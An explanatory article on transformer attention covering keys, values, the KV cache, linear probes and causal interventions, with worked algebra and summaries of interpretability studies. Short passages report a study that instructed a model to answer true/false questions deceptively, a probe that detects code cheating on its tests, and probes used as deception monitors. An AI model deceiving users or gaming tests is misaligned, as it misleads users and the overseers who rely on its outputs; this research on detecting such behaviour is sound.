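# Causality and decodability in transformer attention: keys, values and what probes read from them

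## What are keys, values, probes and interventions?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern large language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of its attention layers stores two vectors for every token, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, the keys help determine how much each earlier token counts, and the values supply what the later token receives from them. Researchers study what information these vectors contain in two ways. Some train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a fact from the vectors. Others intervene by changing the vectors and observing how the model's output changes. The two methods often disagree. Sometimes a probe can predict a fact from the vectors, but altering that fact in them doesn't change the output. An intervention can also change the output through vectors from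 which a probe can't predict anything.

For example, a prompt might contain the sentence "Box F has the needle" among similar sentences about other boxes, and later end with "Box F contains:". The model should continue with "needle". The wording follows the prompts in Wu and Shomali's *Written as a Record, Read as an Address* (2026), which studies what a model stores as it processes text.

### One attention head, step by step

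At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as a learned vector for the token, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. A layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part works on each position separately, so only attention mixes information across tokens (Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026, *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*). Any information about the needle at the final colon therefore got there through attention.

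Attention runs in several parallel units, called heads. For one head, let $x$ be the residual stream at the colon and $x_j$ the residual stream at position $j$, both rescaled by a normalisation step. The head's computation, which goes back to *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), has five steps.

1. Three learned matrices turn residual streams into shorter vectors. The colon gets a query, $q = xW_Q$. Every position up to and including the colon has a key, $k_j = x_jW_K$, and a value, $v_j = x_jW_V$.
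2. The head compares the query with each key and so gives each position a score, $s_j = q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates in a key.
3. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that are positive and sum to one: $a_j = e^{s_j}/\sum_i e^{s_i}$.
4. The head adds up the values in proportion to the weights: $o = \sum_j a_jv_j$.
5. A fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps $o$ back to the width of the residual stream, and the model adds the result to the stream at the colon.

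Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with $d$, the number of coordinates in $q$ and $k$. If those coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d$ before the division. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients are extremely small, which makes learning hard. Their base model had a residual stream of 512 coordinates and eight heads per layer, each with keys and values of 64 coordinates.

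Suppose only three stored positions matter to the query at the colon. The token "needle" has a score of 3, "comb" (from a sentence about Box B) has a score of 1, and the first token of the prompt has a score of 0. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which gives weights of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the head's output is mostly the value stored at "needle".

Keys enter this calculation only inside the softmax, and values only outside it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the query and key matrices as one unit, the QK circuit, and the value and output matrices as another, the OV circuit. The same split can be described more plainly as *routing*, the choice of positions that attention reads from, and *payload*, the content it brings back from them. Queries and keys together determine the routing.

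The word "needle" has nothing to do with the letter F, so the model needs some way to give it a high score when the question mentions only Box F. One way is for attention in an earlier layer to bring the letter F to the position of "needle". A later layer can then form a key there that matches queries about F. A key or value from a middle layer can therefore describe much more than its own token, because it is computed from a residual stream that already contains information from earlier words.

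### The cache, and who reads it

A language model that generates text lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Later text therefore never changes an earlier token's key or value, so the software can compute both once and store them in the KV cache. Laus and colleagues describe its use in two phases. First the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. Then it generates one token at a time, adding each new token's key and value to the cache and comparing the new query with all the stored keys. The model doesn't reuse old queries, so the cache doesn't store them.

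Later positions thus read the entry for "needle" in a given layer, whether they are in the rest of the prompt, the question, or the answer as the model writes it. Each position has its own query, so the same key can get a weight near one from a query about Box F and a weight near zero from a query about Box B. Editing the entry may therefore have no effect on the answer to one question and a large effect on the answer to another. In a decoder-only transformer (the usual design for text generation), information moves between positions only through the cache, as Wu and Shomali point out, so anything about the needle that reaches the colon from earlier in the prompt has passed through some stored entry.

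In the original design, every head has its own keys and values. With $H$ heads, $T$ tokens and head width $d_h$, one layer must store $2THd_h$ numbers, according to *Grouped Value Attention* (2026). For long texts, this takes a lot of memory, and reading the numbers back at every step takes time. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) proposed grouped-query attention, in which each group of query heads shares one key head and one value head. They converted a large T5 model, an older Google model for text tasks, to eight groups and trained it a little further. The time per sample fell from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average score over their tasks fell only from 47.2 to 47.1. A version with one key head and one value head for all queries took 0.24 seconds and scored 46.6.

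*Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes the grouped design as "all but ubiquitous" in modern open-source models. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that 28 query heads per layer share 4 pairs of key and value heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 32 share 8 in LLaMA3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B. Both models take images as well as text. Editing one cached key vector in the Qwen model therefore changes the scores in seven query heads at once, and those heads may serve different functions.

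### Position turns keys and leaves values alone

Nothing in the five steps depends on how far apart two tokens are. Many current models add this information by rotary position encoding, which takes the coordinates of each query and key in pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs turn quickly from one position to the next, others slowly. When a query at position $i$ meets a key at position $j$, only the difference between the two rotations is left, and the score becomes

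$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top R_{j-i}\,k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $R_{j-i}$ is the rotation for the offset between them. García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026), in *RoVE*, stress that the values take no part in this: at equal attention weight, a token contributes the same vector whether it is two positions back or two thousand. (They then propose rotating the values as well.) The formulas in *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) show what this means for storage. The cache holds keys after rotation, and values as they come out of $W_V$.

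So the same residual stream gives different cached keys at positions 5 and 50, but the same value. The rotation destroys no information, since it can be undone. But a direction found in the keys at one position will generally be wrong at another. Anyone who copies keys between prompts has to keep the tokens aligned or undo the rotation first. Wu and Shomali keep them aligned by checking that the two stretches of text occupy identical positions before exchanging entries.

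Some models depart from this layout. According to *Grouped Value Attention*, DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores one compressed vector for keys and values together, plus a small slice for the rotation. The model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further, compressing several tokens into one entry and using that entry as both key and value. The rotation then affects the values too, so the model applies an opposite rotation to the attention output to compensate. Because this cache has no separately stored key, editing only the key would require making two copies of the entry and using one for the scoring step and the other for the summing step.

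### What a linear probe is

A probe is a classifier that predicts some property from a model's internal vectors. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the term "linear classifier probe", and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's uses and limits. In the box example, an experimenter could write a few thousand prompts that put various items into eight different boxes and run the model on all of them without changing its weights. From each run, she would save one vector, say the value at the item's token in layer 14, and label it with the letter of the box. She would then train a linear classifier on most of these pairs. The classifier computes $Wh + b$ from the saved vector $h$ and picks the letter with the highest result. Training changes only $W$ and $b$. The probe's score is its accuracy on the prompts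 left out of training.

With eight equally common letters, guessing gives 12.5% accuracy. Training the same kind of classifier on randomised labels gives a second baseline, which shows how much a probe of this size can achieve without any real relation between vector and label. If the real probe does clearly better than these baselines on held-out data, the letter is *decodable* from that place by a linear probe. The claim always specifies the kind of probe and the place, because a different kind of classifier might succeed where a linear one fails, and a letter that is decodable from the value in layer 14 may be absent from the corresponding key.

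*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a probe's accuracy depends on where in the model it reads. The study ran more than 144,000 linear probe evaluations on vision and language models, comparing eight places inside every layer, including the residual stream, the attention output and several stages of the feed-forward part. For language models, a normalisation step at 60% of the depth gave better accuracy in most evaluations than the usual choice, the residual stream after the last layer. The eight places do not include the keys and values, and the attention output cannot substitute for them because it is already a weighted mixture of values from many positions.

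A probe of this sort shows a correlation between vectors and labels. Ferrando and colleagues add that even a very accurate probe is not evidence that the model uses the information for its predictions, so researchers also use interventions.

### Ablation, patching and adding a vector

An intervention changes an internal vector $h$ to another vector $\tilde h$ during a run and lets the model continue from there. The *causal effect* is the resulting change in the output. For the boxes, one might measure it by how much the gap between the logits for "needle" and "comb" changes, where logits are the raw scores the model gives to possible next tokens.

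Ablation removes something. The experimenter can replace a vector with zeros or with its average over many prompts. She can also remove a single direction $u$ (of length one) and keep the rest, by computing $h - (h\cdot u)u$. For a cached token there is a further option, masking, which sets the token's score to minus infinity so that it gets no attention. These operations sound alike and do quite different things, as the invented scores from before show:

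| Ablation at "needle" | Weight on "needle" | Weight on "comb" | Weight on first token | What arrives from "needle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 | its value, at 0.844 |
| Key set to zero | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 | its value, at 0.212 |
| Value set to zero | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 | nothing |
| Position masked | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 | nothing |

A key of zeros gives a score of zero, which still receives some attention weight. If the value is set to zero instead, "needle" keeps its attention weight but adds nothing to the output, so the total output shrinks. Masking redistributes that weight to the other positions. Ferrando and colleagues also warn that zeros can produce vectors unlike those the model normally produces, in which case a drop in performance may only reflect how unusual those vectors are.

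Patching avoids some of this by using a vector that the model itself produced. The experimenter saves a vector from a run on a source prompt and puts it in the corresponding place in a run on a target prompt. In Ferrando and colleagues' example, the target is "Rome is in", the source is "Paris is in", and the patch flips the prediction from Italy to France. The experimenter can also patch along only one direction $u$, replacing the target vector's component along $u$ with the source vector's. If $h$ is the target vector and $\tilde h$ the source vector, the result is $h - (h\cdot u)u + (\tilde h\cdot u)u$. Wu and Shomali patch the cache in their transplants, replacing the keys and values of a whole stretch of text in every layer.

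The third intervention adds a vector to the hidden state, giving $h + \alpha u$, where the number $\alpha$ sets the strength. The direction $u$ often comes from a probe. A linear probe for two classes separates them by a flat boundary, and its output changes fastest in the direction perpendicular to that boundary. Adding enough of this direction will always change the probe's output, but we have to run the model to find out whether its answer changes too.

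### Which half of the entry does an edit reach?

All three interventions can target the residual stream, the stored key or the stored value, and what we can conclude from the result depends on the target. Suppose we add a vector $\delta$ to the residual stream at "needle" just before layer 14. Ignoring normalisation, this changes the key in that layer by $\delta W_K$ and the value by $\delta W_V$. It also changes the query at that position and, because $\delta$ stays in the stream, the keys and values there generally change in all later layers too. If the answer then changes from "needle" to "comb", we know that the residual stream at that position matters, but not whether routing or payload carried the effect.

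Editing only the stored key in layer 14 has a much narrower effect. Later queries in that layer give "needle" more or less weight, and because the weights sum to one, the other positions lose or gain accordingly. The value stored for "needle" does not change. Editing the stored value instead changes the content "needle" supplies but leaves all the attention weights in that layer the same. This separation holds only within the edited layer, because either edit changes the residual stream at the colon, which can shift its queries in later layers. If the edit comes after the model has processed the whole prompt, the tokens between "needle" and the question have already attended to the original key and value, and some of them may hold a copy of the original content.

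A probe can find information in one half of a cache entry when the model's answer depends on the other half. Suppose a probe reads the letter F from the value at "needle" almost without error. That result alone would suggest that the model keeps the link between box and item in the value. The experimenter then runs a second prompt, in which Box B has the needle and Box F the comb, and patches the value at "needle" from that run into the first. The probe now reads B, but the model still answers "needle" when asked about Box F. When she restores the value and patches the key instead, the answer changes to "comb", even though a probe trained to read the item's name from that key fails.

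## Why does a successful probe not show that the model uses what it reads?

The mismatch in the box example can arise with any internal vector, not just keys and values, because a probe takes no part in the model's computation. To learn whether the model uses the information a probe reads, we need to know how later layers respond when the part of the vector that encodes it changes.

### A direction that later layers ignore

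The simplest case needs only a few lines of algebra. Let $z$ be $+1$ if the needle is in Box F and $-1$ if it is in Box B, and suppose a vector $h$ contains $z$ along a direction $u$ of length one:

$$h = z\,u + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. Suppose also that the rest of the model depends on $h$ only through a single number, $w\cdot h$.

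A probe that computes $u\cdot h$ gets $z$ plus a little noise. The sign of the result is correct with probability $\Phi(1/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $\sigma = 0.3$ that is 99.96%. Now add $\alpha u$ to the vector. The number that the model depends on becomes

$$w\cdot(h+\alpha u) = w\cdot h + \alpha\,(w\cdot u).$$

If $w\cdot u = 0$, the output stays the same for every $\alpha$, including $\alpha = -2z$, which switches the probe's reading from one box to the other. The probe's accuracy depends on $\sigma$ and the effect of the edit depends on $w\cdot u$, and neither constrains the other. If $w\cdot u$ is small but not zero, the edit has a small effect, so how much the model uses the information is a matter of degree.

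In a real transformer, many components read the same residual stream. Each head in the original design maps 512 coordinates to 64, so each of its query, key and value matrices maps at least 448 independent directions to zero. But the eight heads of a layer can together cover all 512, and the feed-forward layers and later attention layers also read the stream. A direction is therefore more likely to have a very small effect than exactly none.

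A model can keep information from the input words that it doesn't use, because nothing in ordinary training forces it to discard it. In his review of probing, Belinkov describes experiments by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), who trained models on data in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property. The property therefore could not help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the models' vectors.

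### Other ways for a probe to succeed

A label can also correlate with something else in the vector. If the prompts always list the boxes in alphabetical order, Box F always comes sixth, so a probe for the letter can succeed by reading the position. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports such a correlation in Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images. A probe on the full vector told two tasks apart at every layer because the tasks used different vocabularies. Intervening on a single layer had the largest effect at layer 5, but the probe's results did not distinguish that layer from the others. A probe restricted to the one direction used in the intervention narrowed the range somewhat, but it still succeeded from layer 0 to layer 15.

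Once the model has computed an answer, attention can also copy it to positions that have no further influence. After the last attention layer, for instance, a probe might read the answer perfectly from the vectors at earlier positions, but no edit to those vectors could change the next token because they have no path to it.

Redundancy causes the opposite mistake. If the model stores the letter along several directions or at several positions, an experimenter can remove one copy and see no change because later layers still have the others. She would be wrong to conclude that the model ignores the letter, or even that it ignored the copy she removed.

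### Control tasks

A probe with enough parameters and training data can also learn the labelling task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem in ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. Their probes predicted a word's part of speech from its vector, choosing among 45 tags. A probe can do well on this task by identifying the word and memorising the tag it had in training. To measure how accurate a probe can be through memorisation, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and attached it to every occurrence of the word. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

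On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Control tasks also changed the comparison between layers. On the second layer, the linear probe had slightly lower accuracy (96.6%) but higher selectivity (31.4 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because word identity is easier to access in the first layer.

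*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), by Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, objects to the design of the control. Under the random labels, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, so a probe does best by only memorising, and the task no longer resembles natural language. Pimentel and colleagues instead propose comparing the information in a vector before and after a function transforms it. According to Belinkov, later work found the two criteria almost equivalent.

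Researchers still adapt the idea to new confounds. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the answer in a patching experiment. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in question scored higher than this control, with an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

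Controls like these make it more credible that the vector contains the information, but they don't test whether later layers use it.

### Removing what the probe finds

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides of them, uses the properties that probes can read from it. They trained a linear probe for a property, projected the probe's directions out of BERT's vectors, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe did more than one point better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the edited vectors to the layer that predicts words. For comparison, they ran the same test with an equal number of random directions removed instead. Before any removal, word prediction was about 94% accurate.

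| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relation | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
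| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing part of speech did far more damage than removing the same number of random directions, which is good evidence that word prediction depends on part of speech. Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, yet removing them slightly improved the predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process these boundaries in earlier layers. The result for syntactic relations is weaker evidence, because removing them took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and removing as many random directions did almost as much damage.

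Whether BERT appears to use phrase boundaries also depends on the task. In the experiment above, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues masked that word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts and phrase ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, respectively, from a baseline of 57.7%. These drops were somewhat larger than those from the random controls. So the finding that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries holds for one stage of the computation and one kind of input.

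Belinkov's review (*Computational Linguistics*, 2022) discusses this work alongside an earlier study with a more favorable result for probes. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used the gradients of a probe for subject–verb agreement to adjust a language model's vectors, and the model then performed better on sentences that test agreement. Some probes do find features that the model uses, but we can't tell which ones from probe accuracy. Belinkov recommends an intervention to test whether the model uses a feature.

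### What it takes to represent something

In philosophy of cognitive science, a state has to do more than correlate with a property in order to represent it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns this into three criteria for neural networks. For the box letter they would be:

- *Information.* A probe can recover the letter from the vectors.
- *Use.* An edit that reduces the information about the letter, and leaves other properties as they were, makes the model's answers worse.
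- *Misrepresentation.* The vector can be wrong about the letter. When the model gives a wrong answer for this reason, correcting the letter in the vector improves the answer.

Harding includes the third because we often use representations to explain errors. Her example is a model that judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. If it does so because it represents "waltzes" as a verb, then editing the vector to indicate a noun should raise the probability of "grammatical".

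The second criterion is difficult because the experimenter wants to reduce the information as later layers decode it, and she doesn't know how they decode it. Harding uses probes as stand-ins for the possible ways of decoding it. The edit should make every plausible and successful probe less certain, because an edit that works against only one probe may leave intact the copy that the model reads. In practice, she could train several probes, or zero random coordinates while training a single probe, which makes it more likely to find all the copies.

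In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings of nested brackets. To close a bracket correctly, the model must find the most recent one that is still open. Probes could decode the depth of nesting and the distance between brackets, but removing the depth directions from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task, and removing a few distance directions barely reduced it. Masking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 points, while masking a random link cut it by 1.4.

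When Sharma and colleagues edited the queries and keys, they found that the directions for depth and distance help determine where the second layer attends. So although the ablation shows that the model can do without these directions in the residual stream, it doesn't show that the model computes depth and distance and then ignores them.

### Counting objects: a mismatch in both directions

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes and patching layer by layer in a vision transformer, a model that cuts an image into square patches and treats each as a token. The model also adds a token called CLS, the only one the final classifier reads. Huang and Chang fine-tuned a 12-layer model on synthetic images of one to ten black shapes until it counted the shapes without error.

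In one experiment, a model was shown an image of a square and a rectangle, and a second image with only the square. It counted 2 objects in the first and 1 in the second. Researchers then copied the vector at the square's token from the first run into the second. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though both images have a square in that place. Copying the vector from the second run into the first changed the answer from 2 to 1. Yet linear probes for the total count did poorly on object tokens in those layers.

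The pattern reversed in the final layers, where probes on object tokens exceeded 90% accuracy but patching those tokens no longer changed the answer. Probes could also read the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final ones.

Huang and Chang offer what they call a preliminary explanation. In the middle layers, attention is still moving information from the object tokens into CLS, so patching CLS there has little lasting effect. Later this transfer stops. By then the count has spread to the object tokens and even to the empty background, but it no longer reaches the classifier from those positions. At the very end of the network, this follows from the architecture.

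Tests on images with more objects suggest that a middle-layer token contains only part of what determines the total. In one, Huang and Chang patched tokens from an image with four objects into an image with only the rectangle. Patching in the rectangle's token alone raised the answer from 1 to 2 in layers 6 to 8. Adding one square's token raised it to 3 in layers 6 and 7. Patching in the rectangle's token with those of any two squares never raised it to 4.

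The experiment covered 20 image pairs and one trained model. Each patch replaced a token's whole vector of 768 numbers, so we know that something in the middle-layer tokens controls the count, but not what it is.

### Taking a probe's direction apart

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe whose direction does affect the model and asked which parts of that direction produce the effect. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a sum $\sum_i f_i d_i$. The directions $d_i$, called features, are the same for all inputs, and only a few of the strengths $f_i$ are non-zero for any one input.

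Tiwari and colleagues gave Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. At layer 20, the probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features first by $|w\cdot d_i|$, the alignment between a feature and the probe's weight vector $w$. They also ranked them by the gradient of the model's output, which measures how strongly the gap between the logits for "True" and "False" responds to a small change in $f_i$. The top 200 of each list had 22 features in common, compared with about 2.4 expected by chance.

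They then subtracted groups of features from the residual stream and counted how many answers flipped. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 such features flipped 27%. Removing equally large groups that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random groups flipped 1%. The probe's output changed more when they removed the probe-only features (0.24 in relative terms) than when they removed the shared ones (0.05). The model still answered with a valid "True" or "False" in every case.

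Removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe changed fewer answers than removing the shared features, even though it took away more of the vector's length on average (13.9% compared with 5.7%). The aligned features' smaller effect therefore can't be fully explained by their being inactive on these inputs. The gap in changed answers narrowed when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the data and removed them on the other half. In that test, removing the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and removing the probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

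The paper's title is stronger than its results. Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so this probe had found something that the model uses. A different set of 16 features, chosen for both their alignment with the probe and how active they were, flipped 17.6%. The mistake here is inferring which features are important from the probe's weights. The evidence also comes from one model and one layer. For a second probe, which detects code that cheats on its tests, the autoencoder preserved only 26% of the probe's signal, and Tiwari and colleagues did not draw causal conclusions from it.

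The ablations also did not make the model's answers more truthful. Removing 16 shared features changed 86 of its answers to 800 statements from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features control which word the model outputs, whether or not that word is correct.

### Control without a successful probe

A model can use information even when a linear probe for it does no better than chance, because the model's later layers are not linear. Elazar and colleagues assumed that a model cannot be using information if a probe for it does no better than chance.

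Suppose a vector has two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and independent of the other, and the property of interest is their product, $z = ab$. The average vector is then the same for both values of $z$. A logistic-regression probe ends up with weights near zero and does no better than chance, and even the best possible straight boundary gets only three of the four combinations right. But

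$$|a+b| - |a-b| = 2ab,$$

and a feed-forward layer with four units can compute the left-hand side. Changing the sign of $a$ then reverses the model's answer, although a standard linear probe had found nothing.

A vector can also contain information the model uses to compute an answer without containing the answer itself. For example, a counting model could store a 1 in each object's token and use attention to add them up. Because that entry would be 1 at every object in every image, no probe could predict the total from it, but setting it to 0 at one object would lower the count by one. Something like this probably happens in the early layers of Huang and Chang's model, where patching an object's token into an empty place raised the count while probes for the total did badly. Similarly, vectors that influence where attention reads can select an answer stored elsewhere.

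Edits can also move a vector in ways that ordinary inputs never do. If $h$ hardly varies along some direction $v$, a probe has nothing to learn from it, but adding a multiple of $v$ still changes the output if $w\cdot v$ is large. So when a steering vector works and no probe finds anything along it, the edit may be moving $h$ along a direction where it hardly varies on normal text.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that function vectors can steer a model even when decoding fails. Adding a function vector to a model's hidden state makes the model perform a task. The paper decodes with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate vector. The logit lens trains no parameters of its own, so a linear probe might still succeed where it fails.

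### What probes are still good for

Probes can still be useful for monitoring, where a signal only has to accompany the behaviour we want to detect. A probe that picks up a by-product of deception can raise an alarm even if later layers ignore that by-product. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) gives an example from medical questions. Adding a fixed direction to the residual stream failed to correct the model's errors, and the probe's confidence on a question did not correlate with the effect of steering ($r = -0.002$). The decodable signal could still help decide when the model should decline to answer.

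The correlation a probe relies on may not hold when the inputs change. Sharma and colleagues also trained a small transformer to make verbs agree with their subjects despite distracting nouns in between. A probe for the number of the subject (singular or plural), which the model needs, was still at least 99% accurate on unfamiliar kinds of sentences. A probe for how many distracting nouns there were, which the model doesn't need, did far worse on those sentences than predicting the average would have ($R^2 = -12.3$). This fits with probes generalising better when they read something the model relies on, but two properties in one small model aren't enough to establish that they do.

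However, a probe can read a signal reliably even if the model doesn't use that signal. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a truth probe fitted in one kind of context failed, while a probe fitted on a mixture of contexts recovered the truth label perfectly. Adding small amounts of the second probe's direction had no effect in two arms of the experiment. For building a monitor, varied training data might therefore be more useful than proof that the model uses the signal.

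Probes are also useful for finding hypotheses because they take little compute. An experimenter can save the vectors once, train a probe for every layer and position, and then run the more compute-intensive interventions only at the promising ones. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes readout and steering together as a stricter test than either alone. Tiwari and colleagues' selection of 16 active features shows that a probe can lead to parts of the network that matter. But a search based on probe accuracy alone would have missed the middle-layer object tokens in the counting model, where patching a single token changed the answer.

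## Why do a key edit and a value edit change the output differently?

An attention head's output is a weighted sum of the stored values, and the stored keys affect only the weights. For one head and one query, a few lines of algebra give the exact change in output after an edit to either vector. This shows why an edit of a given size can change the output a lot when made to one half of a cache entry and not at all when made to the other.

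### Editing a value

Take one head at the final colon of the box prompt, with query $q$, weights $a_i$ and output $o = \sum_i a_iv_i$. After the model has processed the prompt, the experimenter adds a vector $\delta v_j$ to the value at position $j$. The query and the keys stay as they were, so the weights do too, and the output changes by

$$\delta o = a_j\,\delta v_j.$$

This is exact for an edit of any size. The output moves in the direction of the edit, and doubling the edit doubles the change. The size of the change also depends on the token's existing attention weight. At a weight of 0.844, as for "needle" in the earlier example, 84.4% of the edit reaches the output. At 0.002, only 0.2% does, so rewriting the value of a token with such a low weight has almost no effect, whatever the new content is.

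### Editing a key slightly

A key edit $\delta k_j$ first changes the token's score, by $\delta s_j = q\cdot\delta k_j/\sqrt d$. Only the part of the edit that lies along the query affects the score. If keys have 64 coordinates, the experimenter can move the key in 63 independent directions without changing its score for this query.

The softmax then turns the new score into new weights. Raising $s_j$ raises the token's own weight at the rate $a_j(1-a_j)$ and lowers every other weight $a_i$ at the rate $a_ia_j$. Multiplying these rates by the values and adding them up gives

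$$\delta o \approx a_j(1-a_j)\,v_j\,\delta s_j - \sum_{i\neq j} a_ia_j\,v_i\,\delta s_j = a_j\,(v_j-o)\,\frac{q\cdot\delta k_j}{\sqrt d}.$$

A key edit can only move the output towards the token's value or away from it, because the change in the output is a multiple of $v_j - o$. The choice of $\delta k_j$ determines only the sign and size of that change. If the token's value equals the output, a key edit doesn't change the output.

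### Editing a key by any amount

The approximation holds for small edits, but patching usually replaces a whole key. An exact formula is available because a change to one score leaves the other tokens' weights in the same proportions to each other. Let $\bar v$ be the average value of the other tokens, in those proportions. Then $o = a_jv_j + (1-a_j)\bar v$ before the edit and $o' = a'_jv_j + (1-a'_j)\bar v$ after it, where $a'_j$ is the new weight. Subtracting, and replacing $\bar v$ by $(o-a_jv_j)/(1-a_j)$, gives

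$$o'-o = \frac{a'_j-a_j}{1-a_j}\,(v_j-o).$$

The output approaches $v_j$ as the score rises without limit, and $\bar v$ as the score falls without limit. A key edit can therefore only move the output along the line between these two points, whereas a value edit can move it in any direction and beyond the range of the stored values.

If the edit changes the score by $\Delta$, the new weight is

$$a'_j = \frac{a_je^{\Delta}}{1-a_j+a_je^{\Delta}},$$

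which is an S-shaped function of $\Delta$, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, point out. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

Masking a token is the case $a'_j=0$, where the output changes by $a_j(o-v_j)/(1-a_j)$. Setting the token's value to zero instead changes the output by $-a_jv_j$. The masking formula implies that deleting a heavily attended token does little if its value is close to the output. In *Exact finite attention responses from RoPE derivatives*, Huang, Chlon and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this formula for groups of tokens. They masked eight stretches of text one at a time in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, and ranked the stretches by predicted effect on the answer. This ranking correlated at 0.95 to 0.99 with the measured effects, compared with 0.35 to 0.76 for a ranking by attention weight alone.

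### Two tokens

Suppose a query at the colon reads only two tokens, "needle" with a score of 2 and "comb" with a score of 0. The attention weights are then 0.881 and 0.119. For simplicity, let each value be a single number, $+1$ if it favours the answer "needle" and $-1$ if it favours "comb". The output is $0.881 - 0.119 = 0.762$, so the head favours "needle".

| Edit | Weights | Values | Output |
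|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881, 0.119 | +1, −1 | 0.762 |
| Value at "comb" changed to +1 | 0.881, 0.119 | +1, +1 | 1.000 |
| Value at "comb" set to zero | 0.881, 0.119 | +1, 0 | 0.881 |
| "comb" masked | 1, 0 | +1, −1 | 1.000 |
| Score of "comb" raised by 4 | 0.119, 0.881 | +1, −1 | −0.762 |
| Score of "comb" raised by 4, value changed to +1 | 0.119, 0.881 | +1, +1 | 1.000 |
| Both scores raised by 4 | 0.881, 0.119 | +1, −1 | 0.762 |

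Reversing the value at "comb" moves the output by only 0.238, because "comb" gets so little of the query's attention. Raising the score of "comb" by 4 shifts most of the attention to it and moves the output by 1.523, without changing either token's value. An experimenter who edited the value at "comb" instead would have to change it from $-1$ to about $-13.8$ to get the same output. At "needle", which originally has most of the attention, changing the value from $+1$ to $-0.73$ would be enough.

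Once both values are $+1$, raising the score does not change the output, as the sixth row of the table shows. The weights change as much as before, but the head is now averaging two identical values.

The small-edit formula would have predicted a change of $-0.84$ for the raised score, a little over half the true figure.

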